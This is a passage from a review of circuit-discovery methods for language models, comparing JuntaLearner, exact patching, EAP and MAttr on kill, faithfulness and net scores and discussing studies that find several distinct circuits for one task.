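| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact single effects, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Exact single effects, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
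| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The default version of JuntaLearner beats exact single effects by 0.01 on both kill and net, but does not beat them on faithfulness. Ranking the same single effects by absolute value instead of by sign worsens the kill score by 0.08, which is far more than the gain from searching over sets.

Even the 0.01 lead may overstate JuntaLearner's advantage, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose each default for its median score on the same five tasks, from at least 158 training configurations per model. The tuned version has a larger lead, but they picked its best configuration separately for each task and measure, and exact patching has no comparable settings to tune. The default's strongest results are on Llama, where it beats every single-effect and gradient method on all three measures with the tasks pooled.

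Exact single effects do well here even though they can badly misrank individual heads, probably because the kill test suits them. In the earlier IOI measurements, signed noising placed the name mover L9H6 third from last but put S-inhibition and induction heads at the top. Removing enough of those top-ranked heads breaks the task without touching the name movers. A ranking can therefore identify a set of heads whose removal does damage, even if it doesn't predict how much damage or include every head the model uses.

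MAttr's scores reflect its training objective. It beats the default JuntaLearner on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen pairs, but loses on kill in twelve and on net in thirteen. On Qwen3, EAP-IG's signed ranking matches the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score is negative for three, and the same heads tend to rank highest whatever the task.

### Where the time goes

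Exact patching needs more computation as the number of heads grows, but JuntaLearner uses a fixed number of steps, sets and prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching took 97. JuntaLearner was four to seven times faster than exact patching across all the timed runs on that model, but two to eight times slower on the two smaller models.

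These times don't include tuning the method's settings. On a large model, a researcher who can reuse the published defaults saves time, but one who has to retune the method could easily take longer than exact patching would. On GPT-2 small, exact patching takes seconds to minutes, so speed is not a reason to prefer searching for the whole set.

### Does pinning help?

The default settings for all three models pin no witnesses, so the default results in the table come from patching sets without blocking compensation and provide no evidence for pinning. The tuned average for net does include pinning, because versions with pinning had the best net score on all five Qwen3 tasks.

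Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all their training runs to estimate the effect of each setting. They estimate that pinning every later head lowers kill, faithfulness and net on GPT-2 and Llama, but lowers only kill and faithfulness on Qwen3, where it raises net. They suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but they didn't test this. One likely reason for the losses is that pinning blocks the routes through which early heads normally act.

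The evidence for shrinking sets is more consistent but not strong. In the fitted model, starting with large sets improves all three measures on all three language models compared with training on single heads throughout, but each of the nine estimated gains is smaller than its standard deviation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the clearest sign that sets matter, which seems too confident given the uncertainty.

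### How the summary can change the winner

Researchers also have to reduce a curve of scores at different circuit sizes to one number. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example with two rankings for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3. Very small circuits built from the first ranking recover some of the behaviour. Circuits built from the second recover none until they include about 1% of the heads, and then their performance rises above the full model's.

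| Summary of faithfulness | Early ranking | Late ranking | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR (higher is better) | 0.94 | 1.01 | Late |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.05 | Late |
| Capped average on a logarithmic scale | 0.76 | 0.59 | Early |

The choice of summary also changes the comparison between MAttr and JuntaLearner. On twelve model-task pairs from MIB, MAttr has the better CPR, but most of its lead comes from circuits that outperform the full model. CMD penalises such circuits and strongly favours JuntaLearner, which averages about 0.24 compared with 0.92 for MAttr. The logarithmic average favours MAttr again because its circuits recover the behaviour at smaller sizes. On kill and net, JuntaLearner is ahead under all three summaries.

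The logarithmic average is probably the better choice for a researcher who wants to find a few heads to study, and CMD is the better choice for one who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour. If a paper reports only the summary that its method optimises, readers can't easily tell whether the method found a better circuit or only achieved a higher score.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A search over sets also has to choose between sets that work almost equally well. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks. The circuits were almost equally faithful, but any two typically shared only 50% to 70% of the edges that either contained.

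In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different circuits for the same task. (This is not the Chen who sorted edges into AND, OR and ADDER.) After finding one circuit, they trained another mask with an extra penalty for reusing its edges. They tested each circuit with all other edges set to zero, so it had to work alone. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, so the overlap is about twice chance.

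Repeating the search 20 times produced circuits with 11 edges in common. Those 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time, which suggests that the circuits share something important, though Chen and colleagues take the small number of shared edges as evidence that there is no common core.

They then reduced the 11 edges to a chain of three, from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the head L10H7, then to the output. This chain is right 86.7% of the time. That is odd, because L10H7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the correct answer's logit. A likely explanation is that, with everything else set to zero, the head has no information about where to attend and spreads its attention evenly. It lowers the logits of the names it attends to, and "John" occurs twice, so the logit for "John" falls more than the logit for "Mary". If so, the chain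 solves the task in a way the intact model doesn't.

Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the otherwise intact model. Accuracy stayed at or above 99.8% when they removed any one edge but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. If correct, this is an extreme interaction that no single removal could reveal. However, the result needs an independent check because it is hard to reconcile with how the edges connect. Once the last edge in a chain is gone, removing an earlier one should make little further difference.

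The number of different circuits found also depends on what the researcher requires them to reproduce. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning on IOI only to favor the right name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges. The lowest overlap was 34% when they trained it to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. A stricter target seems to rule out many of the alternative circuits, but not all.

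Some of the variety may come from the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as IOI with different numbers of people. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other. For some pairs, including IOI pairs in all three models tested, neither circuit worked on the other variant, so a single circuit found from mixed prompts might combine two mechanisms. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, by contrast, circuits differed in structure but still worked for both rare and common tokens. So different edges alone don't show that the model uses different mechanisms, and testing whether the circuits transfer is more informative.

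The most direct evidence comes from systems small enough to check exhaustively. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues listed every possible explanation of small networks trained on simple tasks and found that several circuits usually reproduced the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) applies this approach to ordinary language models from three families by testing every subset of a chosen group of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In one experiment, zero ablation and resample ablation gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so even the result of an exhaustive search depends on how the researcher removes the components.
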